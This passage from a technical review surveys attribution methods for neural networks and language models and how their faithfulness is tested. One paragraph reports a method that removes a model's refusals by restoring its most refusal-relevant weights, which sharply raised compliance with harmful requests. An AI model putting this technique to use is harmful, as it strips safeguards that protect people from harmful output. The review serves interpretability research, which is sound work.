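Researchers can directly test which internal component of a language model produced an answer by using activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that call for different answers, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and record how the output changes. In a standard task, the first prompt might be "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", and the second prompt swaps the names.

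Each component needs its own forward pass, which soon becomes impractical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (activation in the second run − activation in the first run) · ∂L/∂(activation).

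Here L is the output of interest, such as the difference between two logits, and the derivative is computed on the first run. The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. It is gradient times input with the second prompt as the baseline and the sign reversed, and it has the same weakness as that method.

Suppose a component has activation a and the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − a). Changing a from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. At a = 2 the ReLU is inactive and the derivative is zero, so the gradient-based estimate is −2 × 0 = 0. Changing a from 0 to 2 has a true effect of 1, but the derivative at a = 0 is 1, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2.

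Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the derivative over the path from the original value to its replacement. The derivative is 0 while a falls from 2 to 1 and 1 while a falls from 1 to 0, so the average is 1/2 and the estimate is −2 × 1/2 = −1, which is correct. Doing this separately for every component would be even slower than activation patching. A common shortcut blends the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions and averages each component's gradient over these blends. This takes only a few dozen passes, but each component is scored while all the others change too, whereas activation patching changes one component at a time.

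RelP replaces the gradient in the formula with the coefficient from its backward rules. This does not help in the ReLU example, because an inactive ReLU passes on no relevance either. If a GELU replaces the ReLU, the true effect is still −1. The plain gradient then gives an estimate of +0.17, which has the wrong sign. The basic RelP rules give −0.32, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude.

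Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both estimates on 100 pairs of prompts from the name task and eight models, and measured how well each correlated with activation patching. Their most striking result was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gap was generally smaller for attention outputs. This comparison used the original version of attribution patching and a single task built from templates. In a second test, on subject–verb agreement in a model with 70 million parameters, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

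Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found two reasons attribution patching misses components. The first is saturated attention. If one position's score exceeds another's by 6, its attention weight is 0.998, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score difference is about 0.0025. A patch that reverses the difference to −6 lowers the weight by 0.995, but the linear estimate of the drop is 0.03. Their method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

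The second cause is cancellation. A component might raise the output by 1 directly and lower it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 11 per cent, the estimate drops almost to zero. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In one set of MLP neurons, the three most serious omissions that this corrected were neurons with direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two fit the explanation well. The third had no direct effect, so its omission must have had another cause, perhaps two indirect effects that cancelled.

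On Pythia-12B, recomputing the exact attention weights recovered most of the attention components that the estimates had missed. The repeated backward passes helped less there and noticeably increased the computation required. Kramár and colleagues treat the estimates as a guide to which components to test first by activation patching. They then patch random groups of the remaining components to put a limit on how large a missed effect could be.

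### Building an attribution graph

A list of important components does not show how they affect one another. An attribution graph adds these links. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, build one in three steps:

1. They make a locally linear replacement model, which has the same forward pass as the original but uses RelP's backward rules. Its nonlinear steps act as fixed multipliers, its gradients stop at the queries and keys, and its products pass back half the gradient.
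2. They multiply each MLP neuron's activation by the modified derivative of the target, which is the sum of the five highest logits. They keep the neurons that score above 0.5 per cent of the target.
3. They calculate in a similar way how much each kept neuron contributes to the others. The finished graph links input tokens, neurons and output logits.

Suppose neuron A has an activation of 2 and contributes 1 to neuron B's activation, which is also 2, and the logit is A + 2B = 6. A scores 4, of which 2 reaches the logit directly and 2 passes through B. B also scores 4. The scores add up to 8 rather than 6 because the signal from A through B counts towards both neurons. Scores for neurons in different layers therefore can't be added up as shares of the logit.

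In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built such graphs from learned features instead of neurons. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graphs suggested that the model first retrieves Texas and then its capital, Austin. Later neuron graphs for Llama 3.1 8B suggested much the same steps. The researchers grouped and labelled the nodes by hand, a job that *ADAG* automates.

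Because the gradients are stopped at the queries and keys, the graph for the Dallas question can show that information about Texas reached the last position, but not why attention moved it there. A neuron that the prompt switched off scores zero and does not appear in the graph, even if the answer depended on its being off. The threshold removes weak neurons individually, though many of them together might matter. Graphs made of learned features also have an approximation error, because the features only roughly reproduce a layer's output. A graph can give this error a score but cannot explain what it contains.

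Another limitation is that the multipliers are fixed. They describe how the parts of the output add up for this prompt, and a change large enough to switch a neuron on or off would alter them. An arrow in the graph is therefore an estimate from one forward pass, and researchers still need to check it by changing the activation.

### Failures on real benchmarks

Most tests of these methods use short, artificial prompts. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and programming. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have corrected the response. They then used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits. Only about 200 failures had such an alternative with a logit at least 1 lower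 than the wrong token's. The results provide little information about the other four fifths, many of which may have had no single decisive token.

In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma anyway. The heatmap showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did not have a negative attribution for that comma, whereas in a larger model it clearly did.

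Heatmaps over the input were enough to reveal a fault in most of the selected cases, except in mathematics, where many failures remained unexplained even with an attribution graph. For example, one model calculating 1.0175 to the 20th power got as far as "1.4" and then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. No weighting of the prompt's words would explain this, because the error lies in the arithmetic.

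Tan and colleagues judged by eye whether a heatmap revealed the fault, and the most common fault they found was that the model gave too little weight to relevant tokens. This partly restates the failure, because a model that prefers the wrong token has necessarily found the evidence for the right one too weak. The heatmap is more useful for showing which words the model underweighted. A further experiment gives the heatmaps firmer support. Masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to make the model abandon its wrong choice, though not necessarily for the right one.

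They also compared models of different sizes. Larger models shifted their logits towards the right token, and the relevance of the prompt shifted in the same direction. Much of this agreement is expected, because relevance scores roughly add up to the logit difference. A more informative result is that the instruction itself did not oppose the wrong token in the smallest model but clearly did in the larger ones. Google DeepMind and Microsoft, two of the institutions behind AtP\* and this study, build or sell language models. But both papers are research on the methods, and neither describes a company using attribution to decide whether to release a model.

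### Which method ranks tokens best?

The standard test of an attribution method removes the tokens with the highest scores and measures how much the prediction weakens. Two comparisons from 2026 use versions of this test, and the researchers in both had proposed one of the methods they compared.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three sensitivity scores. The Semantic Scope is the length of the gradient of one token's logit with respect to an input embedding, so it is a plain gradient map for text. The Fisher Scope measures how strongly an input token can push the model's final hidden state in the direction that most changes the whole probability distribution. The Temperature Scope uses the length of that hidden state, which controls how sharply peaked the distribution is.

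Adding the same function to every logit can distort a single logit's gradient, but it does not affect the Fisher Scope, which depends on changes in the probabilities, and these stay the same. The Fisher Scope's proposers do not mention this advantage.

Liu and colleagues removed the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens from 1,000 passages in each of two datasets, using six models. The best Scope significantly outperformed the best baseline in 10 of the 12 settings, but often by a small margin. On LLaMA-3.2 1B, for example, the best Scope scored 1.32 and gradient times input 1.28. Comparing the best of three Scopes with the best of only two serious baselines also gave the Scopes a slight advantage. Still, the Fisher and Temperature Scopes did notably well given that neither uses the token whose probability the test measures.

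*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is closer to AttnLRP and borrows its treatment of the softmax. The method starts from the vector the model uses to calculate the chosen token's logit and passes this backward through the layers. In attention, it assigns half the credit to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. On Llama-3.1-8B, it had the highest combined score on all three datasets. For film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, it scored 30.2, compared with 11.9 for the next-best method. On reading comprehension, it scored 74.8, and simply averaging the attention weights came close with 72.4.

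Jantsch and colleagues also compared their scores for the model's 1,024 attention heads with those from exact activation patching on 200 prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was only 0.39, which they attribute to about 900 heads whose effects were too small to rank reliably.

The two comparisons give conflicting results for older methods. This table shows the scores for gradient times input and integrated gradients, where higher is always better. The scales differ between studies, so only scores in the same row can be compared.

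| Study | Model and data | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2 3B, predicting the last word | 1.12 | 0.69 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-3 1B, predicting the last word | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-3 4B, translation | 1.17 | 1.34 |
| Jantsch and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 8.7 | 14.6 |
| Jantsch and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, reading comprehension | 29.2 | 61.6 |
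| Jantsch and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 1.7 | 11.1 |

The two studies use different models, data and measures, so the cause of their disagreement is uncertain. Numerical error may be one cause, because Liu and colleagues used only 20 points on the path from the baseline, which can be too few for a highly nonlinear network. Neither study included AttnLRP or RelP in its comparisons for input tokens. This omission is particularly serious for Layer-wise Target Propagation, whose backward rules resemble those of AttnLRP and RelP.

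The scale of the scores can also affect how attribution methods rank against each other. Some tests keep each token with a probability equal to its score. If one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, such a test keeps 2.4 of them on average. If another scores them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it keeps 0.6, although both methods rank the tokens identically. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) adjust the scores so that the expected number of tokens kept is the same for every method. After this correction, no method, including their own, was consistently best at finding a set of tokens sufficient for the prediction.

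### Learning the ranking

Researchers can also train attribution scores instead of calculating them from a formula. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives every internal component a score that starts at zero. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components and replaces the others with their activations from a second prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the kept components preserve the original answer. The replacement is partial at first because calculating gradients requires a smooth mask between 0 and 1. After one training step, the scores are on average a version of integrated gradients, and further training improves them.

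The result is a ranking for a whole task rather than a single prompt. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply because the method optimises directly for the intended use and does not require its scores to add up.

On the hidden test set of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked part of the model, divides its logit difference by that of the full model, and averages over parts of different sizes. If the selected parts matched the full model at every size, the score would be about 1. A score of 5.6 means the selected parts favour the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does, probably because the ranking puts components that oppose the answer last. Such a ranking is useful for finding the components that support an answer, but the score is a poor measure of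 how closely the selected parts reproduce the model.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and depends mostly on large selections. They added a second measure, which records how often the right answer still scores highest and gives more weight to small selections. Integrated gradients did slightly better on this second measure for some types of component. Arora and colleagues had also tuned the baselines, including integrated gradients and AttnLRP, themselves.

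Their comparison of rankings is useful whichever measure one prefers. The weaker gradient methods ranked MLP blocks differently from the trained scores but ranked attention heads much the same. AttnLRP and direct interventions gave rankings close to the trained scores for both. This fits the earlier finding that attribution patching fails worst on MLP outputs. The new comparison comes from a different group and covers a wider set of tasks, although the name task is one of them.

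The same training also works on weights. Arora and colleagues used it to rank the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by how much they matter to its refusal of harmful requests. They restored the top 1 per cent of all the model's weights to their values before instruction training. The model's score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score on school mathematics fell only from 81.0 to 79.5. When they chose the same number of weights by expected gradients, compliance rose only to 59.5. The score for following ordinary instructions fell from 74.7 to 47.5 with that method, but only to 71.7 with the trained ranking.

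## Tests of whether an attribution reflects the model

A heatmap is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it matches what a person expects. For the classifier that recognises boats by the water, a heatmap over the hull would be plausible but unfaithful. People who judge heatmaps by eye tend to approve the ones that match their expectations and miss Clever Hans predictors as a result.

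*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image. The detector uses no information about any classifier, yet its output looks strikingly similar to heatmaps from guided backpropagation. The edges often run along the object, so a viewer who expects the classifier to use the object will readily accept them as an explanation.

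### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed comparing a trained model's heatmap with one from a randomised version of the same network. A method whose heatmap stays the same is unfaithful if three premises are true: a faithful heatmap depends on the weights the model learned, replacing those weights with random numbers destroys what the model learned, and a similarity measure can detect the resulting change in the heatmap.

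In the main version of the test, they randomised the network layer by layer from the output layer downwards and recomputed the heatmap after each step, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared heatmaps using the rank correlation of the pixels' scores, with and without their signs, and two measures of visual similarity.

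In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, although its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a CT scan's heatmap looked the same whether the network was trained on true or random diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

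Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their heatmaps hardly changed no matter how many layers had random weights. When the model was trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation map did change, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the attributions from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. When they used absolute values, it stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several steps of randomisation.

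Multiplying the gradient by the input puts the image's shape into the heatmap. Take four pixels with values (0, 0, 1, 1), where 0 is the black background and 1 is a pen stroke. A gradient of (3, −2, 1, −1) gives scores of (0, 0, 1, −1), and an unrelated gradient of (−1, 4, −2, 1) gives (0, 0, −2, 1). Both heatmaps show the stroke, with opposite signs. These scores are correct as contributions, since a pixel equal to its baseline cannot have contributed to any change from it. But the digit's visible shape comes from the image, and only the signs and sizes of the scores depend on the model. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that the multiplication carries the input's structure into the heatmap. They add that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

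Even in an untrained convolutional network, the gradient can highlight edges in the input. Suppose a network slides a filter with random weights (−2, 1) along the pixels 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1, 1, applies a ReLU to each result and adds them up. The filter gives −0.2 on two dark pixels, −1 on two bright ones and 0.6 where dark meets bright. The ReLU zeroes the negative results, so the gradient is (0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0), which is nonzero only at the two pixels beside the edge. Other random weights would give other patterns, but pixels in a uniform region always share the same gradient, so the gradient can vary only near an edge.

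### Objections to the randomisation test

Later critics attacked each of the three premises. Binder and colleagues traced the advantage of noisy heatmaps to the similarity measure. One measure, structural similarity, compares small patches of two heatmaps and includes the factor

(2 · covariance + C) / (variance of the first patch + variance of the second + C),

where C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two related patches with a covariance of 0.5 get a factor of 0.50, and two patches of independent noise get 0.005. In this test a low similarity counts as a success, so a program that ignored the model and printed random dots would get an excellent score.

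An experiment on ResNet-34, a residual network, supported the claim that randomisation leaves much of the model intact. After one late layer was randomised, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The relevance that LRP sent through the skip connection barely changed, and although the relevance that passed through the randomised weights changed a great deal, there was too little of it to alter the heatmap much.

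A theorem by Binder and colleagues gives the probability that strong activations stay influential under random weights in networks without skip connections. For example, one of two equally large groups of units might have activations five times as strong as the other's. If the strong group raises the input of a unit in the next layer, the weak group has only about a 6 per cent chance of raising it more.

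Binder and colleagues suggest repairing the test either by comparing scores only at pixels to which the untouched lower layers respond, or by subtracting the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections and comparing what remains. They admit that both repairs are hard to define formally or depend on the architecture. The repaired test would therefore lose the original's main advantage, which is that it applies to any network.

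Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned whether faithful heatmaps of a trained network and a random one must differ. When an image contains only a digit, the correct heatmap for the trained network shows the digit, and the heatmap for a random network may reasonably show it too. The similarity then comes from the task and is not evidence against the attribution method.

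They therefore designed tasks in which the two heatmaps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to identify only the object from the first of two groups. On these tasks, guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. Its heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network.

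This experiment shows only that guided backpropagation can leave out an object the network has learned to disregard. The network could always ignore the baboon because no label depended on it, and Yona and Greenfeld judged the heatmaps by example, without a numerical score. The experiment does not test whether the method can separate two classes that both matter, and Sixt and colleagues found that it fails at this. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to choose between methods, but they do not conclude that guided backpropagation is a good one.

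Requiring an attribution to depend on the model's weights is a weak test. If someone multiplied every gradient by −1, the map would be wrong about the direction of every effect but would pass exactly as well as the original. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gets gradient times input and LRP through the tests by comparing the gradients of all the logits and setting irrelevant pixels to zero. These changes may well improve the heatmaps, but passing shows only that the heatmaps now depend on the weights, not that they do so in the right way.

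### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A deletion test alters the image rather than the model. The version that Maess and colleagues call pixel-flipping replaces pixels with a placeholder value, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the model's output after each replacement. The faster the output falls, the better the heatmap ranks the pixels that the output depends on.

A deletion test sets inputs to zero in order of their attribution scores and rates an attribution higher if the output falls sooner. For the function f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 0.5), setting x1 to zero first lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, and then setting x2 to zero lowers it to 0. In the opposite order, the output stays at 1 and then drops to 0. Attributions that rank x1 above x2 therefore score better. Because the test uses only the ranking, it gives the same score to the integrated gradients attribution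 of (2/3, 1/3) and the Shapley values of (0.75, 0.25).

Deletion tests also feed the model unnatural images, which is one reason Sundararajan and colleagues did not trust these tests. Binder and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by replacing each region with a blurred copy of itself, which removes the texture but keeps the colours. They concede that the measurements depend on the replacement used.

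The choice of region also affects the result. In the comparison where guided backpropagation and LRP beat the gradient methods, Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 square regions that had the highest average scores. Averaging over a square removes much of the pixel-level noise, but it also favors methods that place their scores in compact areas. That makes the result unreliable for someone who wants to know which single pixels matter.

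### Missingness bias

Masking part of an image can push a model towards a particular class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they mask areas away from the tumour, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still fully visible. They call this systematic shift missingness bias. It affects explanation methods that work by masking, such as LIME and SHAP, and equally affects deletion tests of gradient methods.

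To measure the bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete images. If p_c is the share of masked images assigned to class c and q_c the share of complete ones, the bias is

Σ_c p_c · ln(p_c / q_c).

Suppose the model labels half of the complete scans healthy but 90 per cent of the masked ones. The bias is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if masking left the proportions unchanged.

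Some of this shift may be legitimate, because random masks sometimes cover the tumour, and "healthy" is then a sensible answer. But Sridhar and colleagues report that the shift persists when they avoid masking the central areas, where tumours are most likely to be.

Earlier remedies filled the gaps with realistic content, retrained the model on masked images or changed its architecture. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct only its logits. They replace the list of logits z with Wz + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. A model with four classes has only 20 numbers to fit. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked image matches the original prediction on the complete image, and they recommend a separate correction for each proportion of masked features. The fitting problem is convex, so ordinary optimisation cannot get stuck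 in a poor local solution.

They tested the method on medical images, medical exam questions and tabular data. It consistently reduced the bias and was often competitive with more resource-intensive remedies. On the brain scans, the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest also better preserved the model's confidence when used alone.

The correction always uses the prediction for the complete image as its target, even when the mask covers the tumour. It therefore trains the model to keep its prediction after the evidence is removed, which is a drawback for deletion tests because they depend on the prediction changing. Sridhar and colleagues count the corrected model's greater robustness to masking as a benefit, but part of it follows from this choice of target.

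### Retraining after deletion

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used a test called remove-and-retrain. They delete the highest-ranked pixels from every image, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. A fall in accuracy can't come from the images looking unnatural to the new network, because it has seen such gaps throughout its training. They repeated the training five times for each method and level of deletion to average out chance differences between runs.

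*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) reports that many popular methods did no better on the benchmark than a random ranking of the pixels, and that the order of the methods varied by dataset. Later comparisons used the small photographs of CIFAR-10 because the test takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) required 120 training runs to test eight methods at five levels of deletion, with three repetitions each. Integrated gradients did poorly in that comparison despite satisfying the axioms, while Grad-CAM was among the best.

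*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar division. For integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a DeepLIFT-based version of SHAP, the new network's accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that smoothness was responsible, so they blurred their heatmaps, and the scores rose to about Grad-CAM's level.

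That result is a problem for the test, because blurring a heatmap adds no information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurry attributions, both in this test and in a related one called ROAD. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If every second pixel of a photograph is deleted, a new network can fill in the gaps from the remaining pixels, but it can't recover the contents of a deleted solid block of the same size. Deleting the pixels marked by a heatmap with a few large blobs therefore removes more information than deleting scattered pixels, even if the original model used the scattered ones. The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class, as when a horse-shaped hole shows that the image contained a horse.

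A more basic objection to remove-and-retrain, which also applies to the retraining test of Shah and colleagues, is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose every image carries two marks, A and B, each of which reveals the class, and the original model uses only A. A faithful heatmap highlights A. When A is deleted, the retrained network learns to use B and is just as accurate, so the heatmap appears to have highlighted something useless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone. Remove-and-retrain thus measures which pixels carry information about the label that the remaining pixels lack, which is a property of the data. The deletion test without retraining at least tests the original model.

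A method's rank depends heavily on the choice of test. Elangovan and Ting cite LATEC, a benchmark that applied 20 quality measures to 17 attribution methods, and report that conflicts between the measures made the rankings unreliable.

### Models with known answers

If researchers know which features a model uses, they can check a heatmap against those features. But a trained model may have found a shortcut that nobody intended, so they can be wrong about what it uses. Yona and Greenfeld and, with their block images, Shah and colleagues reduced this risk by designing the data so that only one feature could predict the label. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, set the weights by hand instead of training the model.

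WOMBAT contains 14 graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a graph of atoms connected by bonds and pass messages between neighbouring atoms in each layer. Matuszek and colleagues chose the weights so that each network detects one arrangement of atoms, called a motif. They tested each network on molecules that contained its motif and on more than five million that did not, and found no errors. A correct attribution should therefore rank the motif's atoms above all others.

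Each attribution's score is the probability that a randomly chosen motif atom ranks above a randomly chosen other atom, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and an uninformative one scores 0.5. Each network has two versions that differ only in how the last step combines the atoms' activations. One outputs the maximum over the atoms, and the other uses a formula that levels off at 1. The table gives the average scores over the 14 networks. GNNExplainer, included for comparison, searches for a small part of the graph that accounts for the prediction.

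| Method | Maximum | Levels off at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value, estimated by sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

The second column shows saturation. When only one atom matters, the formula that levels off is 1 − ReLU(1 − P), where P is the product of that atom's final activations. Once the motif is complete, every atom gets a gradient of zero, but integrated gradients still recover the answer. In the first column, integrated gradients lose their advantage because the maximum sends the gradient to only one atom, so if a molecule contains the motif twice, the second copy gets no credit.

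Although 0.999 is close to perfect, integrated gradients ranked every molecule correctly for only 11 of the 14 networks. For one of the other three, they made a mistake in about 15 per cent of the molecules. They typically erred by giving a high score to an atom outside the motif, even though adding or removing that atom never affected the prediction.

Integrated gradients can give a nonzero score to an irrelevant input. Let f(m, z) be m(1 + z), capped at 1, where m stands for the motif and z for another atom, and each is either 1 (present) or 0 (absent). The output is 1 when the motif is present and 0 when it is absent, regardless of z. But integrated gradients follow the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), along which both inputs are partly present and z raises the output until it reaches its cap, about 62 per cent of the way along. The resulting scores are 0.19 for z and 0.81 for m. The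 Shapley value avoids this error because it uses only inputs that are fully present or fully absent, and it gives the correct scores of 0 for z and 1 for m.

Matuszek and colleagues deliberately made this fault worse. They rebuilt one of the networks with extra layers that pass redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. Its predictions for real molecules stayed the same, but integrated gradients ranked all the atoms correctly in only 7.6 per cent of the molecules, down from 100 per cent for the original network. This does not violate implementation invariance, because the two networks give different outputs when atoms are only partly present, as they are along the integration path.

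Hand-set networks follow sharp logical rules, and nobody knows how common these faults are in trained networks. The 14 motifs also exclude rings, which many molecules contain. Matuszek and colleagues strongly caution against using WOMBAT to rank methods. It is mainly useful for finding the cause of a particular failure, which is almost impossible when the network's rule is unknown.

### Small changes to the input

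Smilkov and colleagues found that invisible noise could sharply change a pixel's derivatives while the prediction stayed correct. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues explained this kind of instability by the curvature of the function the network computes. Where the function curves sharply, a small change in the input can change the slope substantially, even if the output hardly changes.

For example, let f(x1, x2) = x1 + 50·x2². At (1, 0), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so only x1 appears to matter. Increasing x2 by 0.01 raises the output by only 0.5%, to 1.005, but changes the gradient to (1, 1), so the heatmap now shows both inputs as equally important.

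A small change δ to the input alters the output by about g·δ, where g is the gradient, and alters the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If δ is at right angles to g, the output hardly changes, but the gradient can change a lot. An image with thousands of pixels has thousands of such directions. A model's owner can therefore make its attributions misleading, so an auditor should not rely on heatmaps alone.

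In a ReLU network, all the curvature is at the kinks. Replacing each ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βu)), when calculating the heatmap softens them. As the input u goes from −0.01 to 0.01, a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, while the softplus slope with β = 10 rises only from 0.475 to 0.525. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that replacing ReLUs with softplus, and max-pooling with a smooth version, made explanations more reliable, as measured by infidelity. SmoothGrad has a similar effect because it averages the slopes on both sides of each kink.

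However, the heatmap then describes a slightly different network. At u = 0, for instance, a ReLU gives 0 and this softplus gives 0.07, and such differences can add up over many layers. A lower β makes the heatmap more stable but moves the network further from the original. Before relying on such a heatmap, a user should at least check that the smoothed network makes the same predictions as the original.

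An unstable heatmap can still be faithful. In the example above, both gradients are correct, and the difference between them reflects a change in the function's sensitivity. Instability mainly limits how far a reader can generalise, because a heatmap for one photograph may not hold for an almost identical one.

Heatmaps can also change when the model does, and the attribution method can affect which model's heatmaps appear most stable. Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's heatmaps at an early and a late stage of training. They measured the overlap between the highlighted areas, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. With LayerCAM, the overlap was 0.78 for InceptionV3 and 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, the order reversed, with 0.64 for InceptionV3 and 0.69 for DenseNet201. Both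 methods are variants of Grad-CAM. The third network, ResNet50V2, had the lowest overlap with both methods.

Elangovan and Ting conclude that anyone who calls a model's explanations stable should name the attribution method. The experiment supports this, but it covers only two methods and one type of image. It also doesn't show which of the two networks really changed less, since training alters a model and a faithful heatmap should reflect that.

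### Whether heatmaps help people

A faithful heatmap may still be useless to the person reading it, and none of the tests so far involves a reader. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that when a network is trained on random labels, an analyst could still mistake its integrated gradients maps for legitimate explanations, because the shape of the digit remains visible. They based this on how the maps looked and did not test any analysts.

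Saporta and colleagues, cited by Elangovan and Ting, tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, on chest X-rays in 2022. All seven were significantly worse than radiologists at locating the relevant findings, and the gap varied with the condition. This comparison tests plausibility, or how well heatmaps match expert judgement. A heatmap that misses the diseased area may misrepresent the model, or it may correctly show that the model relied on something other than the disease.

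In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, which Elangovan and Ting cite, 84 per cent of users had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They had no standard way to resolve these conflicts, and most used rules of thumb. Elangovan and Ting also mention research in which clinicians often considered Shapley-based explanations a poor match for their own reasoning.

Testing whether heatmaps improve decisions requires measuring people's performance, because complaints and preferences do not settle the question. A direct test would show people a model's predictions with and without heatmaps, then ask them to predict what the model will do on new images or to spot its mistakes. The comparison group should see something equally engaging, such as similar training images or an edge detector's output, because a picture that merely looks informative may raise people's confidence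 without making them more accurate. The measure of success should also fit the purpose, since a heatmap could easily help a doctor decide when to overrule the model without helping an engineer find the feature that causes its errors, or the reverse.

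## Clustering heatmaps to find a model's strategies

A heatmap explains only one prediction. A classifier may rely on the animal in one photograph of a horse and on the fence behind it in the next. To learn how the classifier recognises horses in general, a developer needs many heatmaps and a way to summarise them.

An average can hide what the individual heatmaps highlight, as in the ship example, and very different models can have the same average. Suppose each heatmap has only two regions, the bottom left corner and the animal. If a model relies entirely on the corner in three images and entirely on the animal in two, its heatmaps are (1, 0) three times and (0, 1) twice, and their average is (0.6, 0.4). A model whose heatmap is (0.6, 0.4) for all five images has the same average. Covering the corner would remove all the evidence for three of the first model's predictions, but only part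 of the evidence for each of the second model's.

Averaging heatmaps is more useful when a spurious feature always appears in the same place. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a classifier that recognised many horses by a source tag, a small copyright notice near the bottom of the picture. Its average heatmap for "horse" was brightest along the bottom and in the bottom left corner. This indicated where the tag was, but not how many predictions depended on it or what the classifier used in the other images.

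### How SpRAy groups heatmaps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, sorts a class's heatmaps into groups, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of images. It has six steps:

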